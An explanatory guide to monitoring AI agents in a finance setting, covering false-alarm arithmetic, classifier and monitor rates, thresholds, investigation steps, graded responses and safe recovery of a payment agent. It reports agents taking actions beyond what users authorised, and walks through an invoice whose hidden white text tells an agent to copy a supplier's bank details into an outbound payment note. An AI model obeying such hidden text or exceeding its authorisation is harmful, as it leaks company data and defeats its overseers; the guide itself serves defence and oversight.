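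For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Some of them made the same distinction between detector errors and benign true positives. One detector error involved a customer that sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a piece of furniture. Every sale set off an alarm because the same words are a command for deleting part of a database. Another rule correctly found outdated versions of Java at companies that kept using them, which produced many benign true positives. In a third case, analysts spent time on unfamiliar network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

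The 99% in the paper's title is one analyst's estimate of the share of false positives, not a measurement, and the researchers attribute most of these alerts to benign true positives. In their survey of 20 practitioners, one reported a real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 legitimate alerts in 200. The researchers recruited participants through managers and studied conventional security tools, so these figures are only a rough guide to monitoring agents.

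### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper from 2000, showed how the rarity of attacks limits a detector. Let $\pi$ be the share of events that are harmful, $d$ the share of harmful events that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of harmless events that it flags. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alerts that concern harmful events is

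$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates unless $f$ is tiny too. Axelsson imagined a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so $\pi$ is 20 in a million. Even if the detector catches everything, $f$ has to be one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. If $f$ is one in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, which is about 100 false alarms and two real ones a day, because Axelsson treats each group of ten records as one event.

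Catching more attacks improves precision much less than reducing false alarms does. At the lower false-alarm rate, raising $d$ from 70% to 100% increases precision only from 58% to 67%.

Axelsson's numbers were assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents that stop before finishing a task without reporting an error. When the paper's monitor flags 10% of successful runs, 25% of all the runs it flags are real failures if one run in 20 fails, but only 6% are if one in 100 fails.

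Precision measured in a test therefore can't be assumed to hold at a company with a different share of harmful events. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a detector for agents that wrongly claim success. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false claims, and half of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs contained a false claim and that the detector flagged about 5% of the others. If only one run in 600 contained a false claim, about 2% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

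### Precision over 30 days

The fleet of 200 invoice agents makes about 2.4 million accesses in 30 days. At the estimated 40 benign first-seen events a day, a first-seen rule would raise 1,200 alerts that need no action. Suppose two further alerts do need action, one about the Singapore read and one about an agent whose credentials someone has stolen. Precision is then

$$\frac{2}{1{,}200+2}\approx 0.17\%.$$

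The rule raises no alert on 99.95% of harmless accesses, which would look excellent in a product brochure. Two filters improve the result:

| Stage | Benign alerts | Alerts that need action | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-seen events | 1,200 | 2 | 0.17% |
| After predictions from peers remove half the benign alerts | 600 | 2 | 0.33% |
| After approved change records explain 90% of the rest | 60 | 2 | 3.2% |

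Precision is still low, but the team now has 62 alerts to review in a month instead of 1,202, or about two a day. The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The rate of 40 a day holds all month, with no quarter-end and no update to the whole fleet.
- Exactly two events need action. This number is invented, and a real company wouldn't know it.
- The monitor makes no detector errors and raises one alert per event.
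- Predictions from peers work as well for agents as they did for people in Exabeam's test, where they suppressed about half the alerts.
- Change records explain 90% of whatever the first filter leaves. This figure is also invented.
- Neither filter removes either of the two real cases.

The 90% is probably optimistic because the two filters tend to remove alerts about the same events. When a reorganisation gives a dozen agents access to a new ledger, the peer prediction will often remove those alerts before anyone checks the change records, leaving alerts that are harder to explain.

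The last assumption matters most. If a filter removes one of the two real cases, precision is 1/61, or 1.6%, and the queue looks much the same as before, but the company has missed half of what it was looking for. It can't detect that loss from precision alone, and if it judges filters only by how much they shorten the queue, it will come to prefer aggressive ones.

### Combining signals

A monitor can also use other signals to decide which first-seen events deserve attention. It is easiest to calculate their effect with odds. Two real cases among 1,200 benign ones are odds of 1 to 600. A signal multiplies those odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often it accompanies events that need action than benign ones:

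$$\text{new odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\frac{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{needs action})}{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{benign})}.$$

If the odds start at 1 to 600 and three independent signals each multiply them by 10, they become 1,000 to 600, a probability of 62.5%. But if all three signals repeat the same information, the odds are multiplied by 10 only once and become 10 to 600, a probability of about 1.6%.

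Suppose each of the three signals appears in the two real cases and in 10% of the benign events, which is 120 events. If the signals occur independently in benign events, about 1.2 benign events a month will have all three, so the real cases will be two of about three events with all three signals. If the signals always occur together, the same 120 benign events will have all three, and the real cases will be two of 122.

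The Singapore read might trigger three signals: an unfamiliar ledger, an unfamiliar storage region and an unfamiliar source of bank details. All three arise because the agent opened one ledger, which is stored in Singapore and contains supplier records. A monitor that multiplies the odds once for each signal therefore counts the same event three times.

A company can check whether the signals are independent among benign events, even without a confirmed attack, by counting how many benign events have all three. One or two in a month would be compatible with independence, but 30 would not. With 30, the probability that an event with all three signals needs action is 2/32, or about 6%. The company can also use the log to find the maximum strength of a signal. A signal that accompanies 10% of benign events can multiply the odds that an event is harmful by at most 10, because it can't accompany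 more than 100% of harmful events.

An analyst can test whether several simultaneous anomalies are likely to be chance by calculating how often they would coincide if they were independent. For example, if an unfamiliar origin, an unfamiliar client program and an unusual start time each occur in 1% of runs, all three would coincide by chance about once in a million runs. The fleet makes 6,000 runs a month, so that would happen about once in 14 years. But all three can also change on the same night when a vendor moves an agent to a new platform, so ruling out chance does not establish that there was an attack.

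The same doubt applies to a claim in an online summary of the Salesforce talk *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* that a behavioural model provides enough statistical confidence to respond automatically instead of flagging activity for review. One unusual session can differ from the user's, the agent's and the organisation's baselines at once, so the confidence depends on how often harmless sessions differ from all three.

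Commercial products often add scores instead of multiplying odds. Lin (2017), in *Too Many Alerts… Just Give Me the Interesting Ones!*, describes how Exabeam weights each indicator by the estimated probability of an attack when it triggers. Indicators that trigger often, such as first-time access, therefore add much less to the total than rare ones. The weights can also differ between users. This weighting deals with noisy indicators but not with overlapping ones, since three rules about the same ledger still add three scores. A simple precaution is to group signals that share a likely cause and count only the highest score in each group. Rarity is also an imperfect guide to risk, because a rule may trigger rarely for an innocent reason, such as an agent opening a ledger only at year-end.

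Tuning the weights may matter less than removing overlap between signals. Naagarajan and Streif added three signals with equal weights and got an AUC of 0.859 for separating failed runs from successful ones. Tuning the weights on known failures raised the AUC only to 0.862. The small difference is encouraging for a company with no confirmed cases to learn from, though the test concerned unfinished customer-service tasks, not unauthorised access.

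Combining alerts can work well when the signals add new information. Roelofs et al. (2024) tested a model that combines weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and it detected 592 attacks with two false positives. However, the model works on alerts that other tools have already raised, so an attack that set off none of them would not count as a miss. The study also predates widespread use of agents.

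### Thresholds based on review capacity

If the monitor raises 40 alerts a day and the team can investigate ten, the threshold is the score that 25% of alerts exceed. Nobody has reviewed the other 30, so they can't be counted as false alarms. If the scores had no connection with harm, each real case would have a 25% chance of review, and the team would miss an average of 1.5 of the month's two real cases. Good scores improve those odds, but filters that safely remove benign alerts help more. If filtering cut the volume to two alerts a day, the team could review them all without a threshold.

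When alert volume rises, a fixed threshold gives reviewers more work, while a daily top-ten rule keeps the workload constant but leaves more alerts unreviewed. If the quarterly close produces 600 alerts in one night, a threshold that normally passes a quarter of alerts could pass 150, and a top-ten rule would leave 590 unreviewed. Neither is acceptable for the most severe events, such as an agent changing a supplier's bank details, so these should go to a person regardless of their score or the length of the queue.

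Naagarajan and Streif set their threshold using only successful runs. They choose the share of these runs that the monitor may flag (10% in their main results) and set the threshold so that this share scores above it. The 200 invoice agents each run once a night, so a 10% limit would mean about 20 false alarms a night. A team that can review only ten a night would need a 5% limit. This method requires a set of runs that the company trusts, but no examples of misuse.

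The team could also reserve two of its ten daily reviews for alerts chosen at random from those below the threshold. This would quickly uncover a common problem that the scores rank too low, but it is much less useful for finding rare ones. If the team reviews 60 such alerts in a month and none needs action, the share needing action could still be as high as about 5%, or 48 of the 960 alerts below the threshold.

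### Thresholds based on costs

Capacity determines how many alerts a team can review, but not how many are worth reviewing. Let $p$ be the probability that an alert needs action. If an investigation costs €40 and a timely one prevents a loss of €20,000, it is worthwhile whenever

$$p>\frac{40}{20{,}000}=0.2\%.$$

With these invented prices, reviewing the unfiltered queue, at 0.17%, would cost slightly more than it saves. Reviewing the filtered queue, at 3.2%, would easily be worth the cost.

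Interrupting the agent requires a higher probability because an unnecessary interruption has its own cost. If holding a night's payments for no reason costs $I$ and failing to stop a harmful run costs $M$, the company should hold them automatically when $pM>(1-p)I$, which gives

$$p>\frac{I}{I+M}.$$

If an interruption costs €2,000 and a miss costs €20,000, the threshold for holding payments is 9.1%. An alert from the filtered queue falls below this, so it should go to a reviewer without stopping the payments. An event supported by three independent signals, at 62.5%, would justify a hold. If the signals repeated one another, the same event would be at 1.6%, and a hold would probably cost more than it saved.

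Research on robots shows how hard this condition can be to meet. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors that stop and reset a robot when they predict failure. For one robot-control model, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but it would have been worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 1.01% of successful runs. Its actual rate was 7.25%. For a second model, the limit was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. The study measures losses in robot time, which is far easier to put a value on than a data leak.

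*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) recommends different thresholds for automatic intervention and for alerts to people. On runs of a coding agent, a strict threshold produced no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. A looser one caught 85.2%, with a precision of 86.4%. The monitor's *lift* on this dataset was only 1.02. Lift usually measures how much more common failures are among flagged runs than among all runs, so most of the runs had probably failed. The test would then have included few successful runs that could cause false alarms, and a company whose agents rarely fail shouldn't expect precision this high at either threshold.

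A company can sometimes wait before acting on a signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them. If the invoice agent finishes its payment file at 04:00 and the bank collects it at 09:00, a reviewer has five hours before holding the file would delay any payments.

### False-alarm rates measured on agents

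Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the most useful published false-alarm rate from an agent in everyday use. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier determines whether to block actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage checks the actions flagged by the first. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of benign actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

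The 0.4% is the share of benign actions that the classifier blocks. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 17% of the classifier's blocks would be correct. At a 0.4% rate, the invoice agent's 400 accesses a night would produce 1.6 false alarms, and the whole fleet would produce 320. Anthropic can tolerate this rate because a false block usually leads to just one retry, in which the agent looks for another approach. A person becomes involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The same rate could overwhelm a team that investigates every alert.

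BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks and produced very different figures. Auto mode blocked 22 of 111 benign actions (19.8%) and missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority. Of its 49 blocks, 27 (55%) were correct. That is much better than the 17% in the example above, but only because 56% of all the actions in the test exceeded the agent's authority. A blocked action was no more likely to have exceeded it than an action picked at random.

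Companies also report how often a system intervenes, but that rate alone doesn't show that the system works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 benign actions has about a 10% chance of at least one denial, so all of the denials at Gusto could be false alarms.

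Other published figures also measure different things. *AgentForesight* (2026) compares language models that audit agents' runs on a benchmark, and *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a rate for monitors that check recorded runs against formal rules. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system in daily use but reports only its alert volume.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
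|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.4% | Benign actions blocked in employees' real use |
| BestHub | 19.8% | Benign actions blocked in ambiguous test tasks |
| *AgentForesight* | 2.4% to 98%, depending on the model | Safe benchmark runs flagged |
| *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* | 29.3% | Benign recorded runs flagged, cited from earlier work |
| Tarre | About 1,000 in five months | Moderate alerts from tens of millions of runs, many caused by red-teaming |

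A monitor that raises no alerts has no measurable precision. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an observer that ran in a working agent system for 12 days and raised no alerts. Its precision would be zero divided by zero, so the paper correctly reports none. The paper does count the absence of a flood of false alarms as a result, which is fair, but a monitor that had stopped working would also have raised no alerts.

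None of these figures measures first access to a ledger, a region or a data path. When a company tests its rules on old logs, someone who knows the agents' tasks should classify a sample of the alerts as real or false, because a count of alerts alone doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

### How false alarms affect reviewers

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false. Even the filtered queue in the running example has too many false alarms by that standard. In a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 12 of 20 respondents agreed that the number of alerts was overwhelming and four disagreed. They acknowledge that an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that security staff did not consider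 false positives a significant problem. The findings may differ partly because some analysts don't count benign true positives as false.

The best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

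Anthropic was arguing for automatic review. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so people protecting their employer's payments might be more careful. Unlike a permission request, a security alert indicates that something is unusual. Still, the drop within a session is a reason not to ask the same person to approve dozens of harmless events in a row.

Reviewers also make mistakes on alerts they do examine. In a field study of 12 people in a security operations centre, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found that 83% of decisions about whether an alarm was true or false were correct, although participants rarely justified them well. If reviewers of the filtered queue were wrong about 17% of both harmful and benign alerts, they would escalate about ten of the 60 benign alerts each month and have a 31% chance of dismissing at least one of the two that needed action.

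## Investigating alerts and responding to them

A reviewer who makes the same checks in the same order is less likely to skip one. For an alert about an agent's first access to something, this order works well:

1. Confirm the record. Find the access in both the tool gateway's log and the application's own log, rule out a detector error such as a renamed ledger, and save copies before the logs expire.
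2. Identify the agent and its owner.
3. Compare the access with the version of the declared scope in force at the time.
4. Look for approved changes and for software releases that affect the model, the prompt, the tools or the application.
5. Read the task and the agent's earlier actions, back to whatever first led it to the new resource.
6. Work out what data the agent obtained, where the data went, and what will happen next if nobody acts.
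7. Choose a response and write down the reason.

The reviewer should start with the quick checks, but shouldn't wait until step 6 to prevent an imminent and irreversible effect. If the bank will collect the payment file in 20 minutes, the reviewer should hold the file and then investigate.

Finding the owner can be hard. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports on thousands of agents that the vendor Arrakis Security examined in its customers' systems. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days but still had working credentials. Some of these agents may run quarterly, but 44% had not run in 180 days. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says nobody removes unused agents because in most companies nobody owns them. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through a web address that doesn't verify the caller.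 When a long-unused agent sets off an alert, the reviewer should therefore find out who started it.

A change record shows that an access was authorized only if it names the agent, the resource and the action, and if somebody approved it before the access. A ticket that someone files at 09:30 can explain a read at 02:14, but it can't approve it retroactively. A software release can also explain an access without making it legitimate. A new version of the lookup tool that searches every subsidiary's books would account for the Singapore read, but the tool would still need fixing.

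### The same read with two causes

Suppose the invoice agent reads one supplier record in the Singapore ledger at 02:14 on 6 October. The table shows the seven steps in two cases, one where the read was part of an approved expansion and one where an instruction hidden in an invoice caused it.

| Step | Approved expansion | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Both logs show the read | Both logs show the read |
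| Agent and owner | invoice-matcher-07, head of accounts payable | invoice-matcher-07, head of accounts payable |
| Scope | Version 4 leaves out Singapore | Version 4 leaves out Singapore |
| Changes | A ticket approved on 2 October gives the agent Singapore's invoices | No ticket and no recent release |
| Earlier actions | It opened an invoice addressed to the Singapore subsidiary | It opened an Irish invoice with white text telling the reader to copy a Singapore supplier's account number into the payment note |
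| Data and effects | The bank details serve to pay that supplier | The bank will pass the note to the invoice's sender after 09:00 |
| Decision | Release the payment and update the scope | Hold the payment and isolate the invoice |

The two cases are identical until the fourth step. A reviewer who stopped at that step would still judge both correctly, but only because the hidden instruction arrived when no ticket covered Singapore. If the instruction had arrived a week after the expansion, the ticket would have seemed to explain the read. The reviewer should therefore check the agent's earlier actions even when a change record matches.

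The approved expansion needs a new ledger code in the scope, and the list of storage regions must include Singapore. Somebody responsible for compliance should also confirm that the supplier's details may leave the country.

Revoking the agent's credentials would not solve the problem of the hidden instruction, because another agent that reads the invoice might follow it too. The security team should move the invoice out of every agent's reach and search the other inboxes for copies. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends quarantining harmful material and recording where it spread before deleting anything, because a clean-up can destroy the evidence. The team also has to find each copy of the account number, for example in the payment file or the agent's memory. The survey's measure of how complete a recovery is covers only the copies that investigators have found.

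### Graded responses

Blocking and ignoring are the extremes, and there are useful steps between them.

| Response | Effect on the invoice agent | Suitable case |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | None | It reads the second Irish ledger after a scope update |
| Ask the owner | None until the owner answers or a deadline passes | It reads Singapore, and no data has left the company |
| Require approval | It waits before each further read of Singapore | The explanation is unclear and the work can wait |
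| Restrict to reading | It can match invoices but can't create a payment file | Its output is in doubt |
| Pause | It stops at the next safe point | It may be following an attacker's instructions |
| Revoke credentials | Nobody can obtain new access with its identity | Someone else has its credentials |

A read-only restriction must also block the agent from sending email or calling outside services. It is the wrong response when the agent's ability to read the data is itself the concern, because the agent would keep collecting data.

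*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six similar interventions: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. "Modify" rewrites an action before it takes effect, for instance by replacing an account number with a reference code. "Defer" waits for a condition to hold, and if it doesn't hold by a deadline, the system chooses another response. A question to the owner needs a deadline too. If the head of accounts payable is asleep when the alert arrives, the system could wait until 08:30 and then hold the file if nobody has answered.

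Tallam argues that the six interventions cover every decision a company would need, but offers no formal proof and has not tested the full system on live agents.

The response should affect as few agents as possible. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of the vendor JetStream Security compares stopping a whole agent system to closing an assembly plant because one machine has failed. His company's product isolates and restarts a single agent. Restarting helps when the agent is stuck in a loop, but if the cause is an instruction hidden in, say, an invoice, the agent may read it again after the restart.

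### Risk-based blocking in Entra

Entra's detections raise an agent's risk level but don't block the agent. Entra blocks agents through *Conditional Access*, a set of policies that determine whether it issues an access token. Microsoft warns that without a policy that uses the risk level, Entra can label an agent high-risk and keep issuing tokens to it. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* describes a ready-made policy that blocks high-risk agents, and a company can add its own policy for medium risk. A reviewer who has established that an attacker controls the agent can select "Confirm compromise", which sets the risk to high and triggers the block.

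For an agent that signs in with its own identity, blocking is the only control that Microsoft offers. Such a policy has several gaps:

- Entra applies it when it issues or refreshes a token. Microsoft supports near-real-time enforcement for some resources and events, but elsewhere a token that the agent already holds may work until it expires.
- It doesn't cover on-behalf-of access, for which Entra applies the user's policies.
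- Some agents have a separate user account with a mailbox, and that account needs its own policy.
- An agent that uses an API key bypasses Entra altogether.
- In report-only mode, which Microsoft recommends at first, the policy blocks nothing.

To cut off the invoice agent completely, the security team may therefore have to block new tokens, delete API keys and end open sessions in the accounting application. The team should try this on a test agent before an emergency. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* also describes a temporary block on all of a company's agents. It recommends running the block in report-only mode first, which is hard to do once an incident has begun.

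Disabling an agent doesn't remove its permissions, so an administrator who re-enables it months later restores all of them without a new approval. After either version of the Singapore read, the team should remove any permission the agent no longer needs.

### Checks before an action and alerts afterwards

Tallam uses the term *action commit* for the moment when a tool call takes effect outside the agent's system. Somebody can stop the action before that moment by not sending it, but afterwards they have to undo or repair its effects, if that is possible.

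A check before the action has to be fast, and it works well for exact rules, such as whether the Singapore ledger is in scope. A later review can cover the whole run, including an invoice the agent opened earlier and a payment note it wrote later. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends. On that schedule, a review of the invoice agent's run would arrive by 04:30, before the bank collects the file at 09:00 but too late to stop an email the agent sent at 02:20.

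Many companies check authorisation much less often. IT Brew reports that in the survey Cequence Security sponsored, 37.6% of organisations relied on periodic policy reviews and 21.3% on standing permissions. A quarterly review might catch the Singapore permission, but too late to stop that night's payment.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a response that begins immediately after an agent acts. Each of its rules names a tool, describes an incident in plain language and gives steps for containing it. After using that tool, the agent checks whether the incident occurred. If it did, the agent carries out the steps, ends its task and writes a new rule to block similar plans.

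The researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky tasks, and 567 of them led to an incident. The system detected 542 incidents (96%). On average, the check took about seven seconds and the response about ten more. But the researchers considered the harm irreversible for 18 of the 25 types of incident, including reading sensitive files and posting them online. In those cases, detection within seconds could at most prevent a repetition.

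The system raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks in a simulated home and a web browser, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The test of ordinary work was also limited because the agent failed 27 of the 35 browser tasks for unrelated reasons. The checks made safe tasks take at least 40% longer.

A more serious concern for the invoice agent is that AIR has the agent judge its own actions. A hidden instruction that makes the agent read a ledger might also make it conclude that nothing is wrong. A separate program should check access to ledgers, and a person should handle the uncertain cases.

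### Stopping a payment run safely

Ending the task after an incident, as AIR does, can itself cause damage in a finance department. Suppose somebody stops the invoice agent after it has written 25 of the night's 40 payments to the payment file. If the bank collects the unfinished file, 15 suppliers go unpaid. If an administrator then reruns the task from the beginning and the bank also collects the new file, the company pays 25 suppliers twice.

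An agent that stops partway through posting entries can leave the books inconsistent. For example, if it records a charge between two subsidiaries in the German ledger but not the matching entry in the Irish one, the group's accounts no longer balance.

An expired credential can be as disruptive as deliberately stopping an agent. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) quotes a network administrator whose company had a major outage because an agent was using an expired credential. The company took a long time to find the cause because it had almost no audit trail for non-human accounts.

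An agent that makes payments can be designed to recover from an interruption. It can write the payment file under a temporary name that the bank ignores, and a separate program can rename the file once the number of payments and their total match the approved invoices. Each payment can also carry an *idempotency* token, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeated request, so that restarting the agent doesn't repeat payments already made.

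For work that spans several systems, Tallam recommends the *saga pattern*, which pairs each step with another that compensates for it. If the agent stops after posting the German entry, the recovery program posts a reversing entry there instead of deleting the original, because the accounts need a record of both. When several steps need reversing, the program starts with the most recent.

Some actions cannot be undone. Tallam proposes that companies classify actions as fully, partly or not compensable, and require explicit authorisation for irreversible ones. Reversing an entry also becomes harder once another agent has used it, for example in a tax calculation.

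The invoice agent's stop and restart procedure might look like this:

```text
to pause:
    finish the current payment or discard it
    start no new payment
    leave the file under its temporary name
    save the logs, the scope version and the last payment's ID

to resume:
    load the current scope and permissions
    remove any material that caused the pause
    check every payment already in the file again
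    continue after the last payment's ID
```

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing rollback in advance, because recovery can require restoring earlier versions of tools, settings and memory as well as the old prompt.

The renewed check on resuming matters even if the restored data is exact. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a security study of rollback in agent systems, shows how a genuine approval can become attached to something nobody approved. For instance, if a reviewer approves the payment file at 03:00 and the agent changes it at 03:10, a restart can restore the 03:00 approval alongside the 03:10 file, even though the approval no longer applies.

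If someone has stolen the agent's credentials, the team should revoke them at once and accept the extra recovery work, because waiting for a safe point gives the thief more time.

### How decisions affect later alerts

The label a reviewer chooses can change what the monitor reports next. Microsoft provides two labels for an agent that turns out to be harmless. "Confirm safe" marks a false positive, sets the agent's risk to none and signals the system to avoid flagging similar activity. "Dismiss risk" can mark a benign true positive, and the system should then continue to flag similar activity. For the equivalent label on sign-ins, Microsoft's examples of benign true positives are a known penetration test and known activity by an approved application.

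"Confirm safe" is appropriate when the monitor wrongly flags a renamed German ledger as new. "Dismiss risk" is better for the approved expansion into Singapore, because the alert was correct and the next unfamiliar resource should trigger another. But repeated alerts about legitimate activity tempt reviewers to choose "Confirm safe" just to stop them. Microsoft's description of "Confirm safe" doesn't define "similar", so reviewers can't tell how many later alerts it will suppress.

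A company's own monitor can store the decision more precisely. If Singapore's invoices are now part of the agent's job, the right place for the decision is the next version of the declared scope. If the agent is only covering for a clerk who is away for two weeks, a temporary exception is enough:

```yaml
exception: EX-31
agent: invoice-matcher-07
allows: read supplier records in SG-01
max_records_per_run: 50
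reason: cover for Singapore accounts payable
approved_by: head of finance, Singapore
expires: 2026-10-20
alerts_suppressed: 9
```

The exception doesn't cover posting to the ledger or reading payroll there. The count of suppressed alerts helps the reviewer decide whether to renew the exception. The agent's permission should expire on the same day as the exception. In Entra, an administrator can grant access through an *access package*, which can have an expiry date and an approver. Microsoft notes that permissions granted directly to an agent have no built-in expiry.

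Some products learn from reviewers' labels which alerts to suppress. *Reduce False Alerts*, by Xiao Lin, describes a model from Splunk, a security software company, for monitoring users and devices, not AI agents. The model compares each new alert's embedding with those of alerts that analysts have tagged as false, and by default tags the new alert as false if the similarity is above 0.99.

In a demonstration with artificial data, an analyst tagged one network alert as false, and the model then tagged 37 of the 49 alerts in that category. All 49 were known to be harmless, so the demonstration showed how much work the model can save but not how many real attacks it would tag as false. Splunk sensibly leaves the tagged alerts visible. But the model doesn't learn when an analyst removes a tag, so anyone who finds a wrong label has to correct the resulting tags by hand.

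The two versions of the Singapore read involve the same agent, ledger and action, so their alerts could be nearly identical. If a reviewer labels the approved read safe, a later read caused by a hidden instruction may automatically get the same label.

A wrong label does more harm, because it turns one mistake into many. Suppose an attacker sends a similar invoice every week for four weeks, and a reviewer has a 17% chance of wrongly dismissing each alert, the error rate in the field study of security analysts. If the four decisions are independent, the chance of missing all of them is

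$$0.17^4\approx 0.08\%.$$

If the first "safe" label suppresses the other three alerts, the chance remains 17%. Real decisions are not fully independent, since a reviewer may repeat a mistake, but a second reviewer could correct it.

The company can limit the damage by never applying learned suppression to access outside the declared scope. It should also store the label that caused each suppression alongside the alert, so that if the label proves wrong, the monitor can reopen every alert suppressed because of it. The company should also review rules that block future actions, because Xiao and colleagues found that some rules written by a language model were too broad and others too narrow. In the case of the hidden instruction, a rule that blocks only one exact sentence would miss a paraphrase, and a rule that blocks all access to Singapore would stop the approved work.

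### Who decides what

In a 1Password survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies, respondents disagreed about who is accountable when an agent causes harm, and 65% thought it should be someone other than the person who currently is. Five per cent said that the agent itself was accountable. Help Net Security's report of the survey doesn't divide the duties any further, but for the invoice agent they could look like this:

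| Role | During an alert | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agent owner (head of accounts payable) | States whether the task needs the access; authorises a pause | Updates the scope |
| Security team | Confirms the record, looks for an attack, revokes credentials | Maintains rules and suppression |
| Data owner (head of finance in Singapore) | Judges how sensitive the data is and whether the agent may use it | Approves and renews exceptions |
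| Financial controller | Decides whether to hold or release payments | Approves corrections to the books |

In Entra, the sponsor is responsible for authorising a suspension during an incident. The company should also fill Entra's optional "owner" role, which includes incident response. Microsoft warns that without an owner, an intruder's access could last until the next manual audit rather than just a few minutes.

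Nobody should approve an exception for their own convenience. If an agent uses the financial controller's delegated permissions, someone other than the controller should judge whether it went too far. The company also needs rules for the night shift. For example, the security team could have standing permission to hold a payment file until 08:30, but only the financial controller could cancel the file.

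### Measures and the Salt Labs survey

A company can track how well this process works with a few numbers, but some of them are easy to improve by doing worse work.

| Measure | Caution |
|---|---|
| Time from access to decision | Closing alerts without reading them improves it |
| Time from decision until access stops | Test it with tokens that are already open |
| Share of alerts with a reachable owner | A name in the inventory is not enough |
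| Share of exceptions reviewed before expiry | Automatic renewal should not count |
| Share of closed alerts that a second reviewer reopens | The second reviewer needs a random sample |
| Share of interrupted runs recovered without missing or duplicate payments | Practice runs should count, since real ones are rare |

The first measure depends on its starting point. If the agent reads the ledger at 02:14, the alert arrives at 06:00 and the reviewer decides at 06:40, the decision came 40 minutes after the alert but almost four and a half hours after the access. The company was exposed for the longer time, and the shorter one measures only the reviewer's speed.

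For comparison with other companies, there is a 2026 survey by Salt Labs. Its sponsor is Salt Security, a vendor that sells protection for agents and for the interfaces through which programs exchange data. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* puts the number of respondents at more than 380 security and technology professionals. Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026) gives these results:

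| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Can consistently trace the full path of every agent, from instruction to outcome | 12.5% |
| Could reconstruct an agent's actions from yesterday in minutes | 15.7% |
| Would need hours or days of manual work to do so | 64.5% |
| Can automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly | 17.5% |
| Confirmed or suspected an unauthorised or unintended action in the past year | 49.8% |

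Salt Security leaves out the word "suspected" in its headline that half of organisations "have had" an AI do something unauthorised. Of the respondents who reported such an action, 32.5% said an agent had reached data it should not have had, which is about 16% of the whole sample. The answers are all self-reported, and they favour the kind of product Salt Security sells.

The answers about tracing matter for triage. The reviewer of the Singapore read has less than seven hours between the access and the bank's collection. A company that needs days to reconstruct the run can't find the hidden instruction in that time, but it can still hold the file. The 17.5% is harder to judge, because an automatic stop is not always an advantage. A company whose payment runs can't recover from an interruption may be right to have a person decide, provided that someone with the authority to do so is available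 at 02:14.

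## Testing the monitor

A company can test before an incident whether its monitor and its staff would respond in time. It can replay old logs through its rules, run the rules on live activity without blocking anything, and stage harmless accesses that should raise alerts. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, also lists unit tests, which run a rule on a few sample records to check its logic. These tests are quick, but they can't show whether real records will reach the rule.

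### Replaying old logs

In a replay, the monitor processes past records in order, as if they were arriving now. Elastic's *Validate and test rules* describes a preview that shows, without creating alerts, what a rule would have detected. It suggests a period of 7 to 14 days to cover weekdays and weekends. For the invoice agent, the replay should also include a month-end and a quarter-end, when first-seen events are most common.

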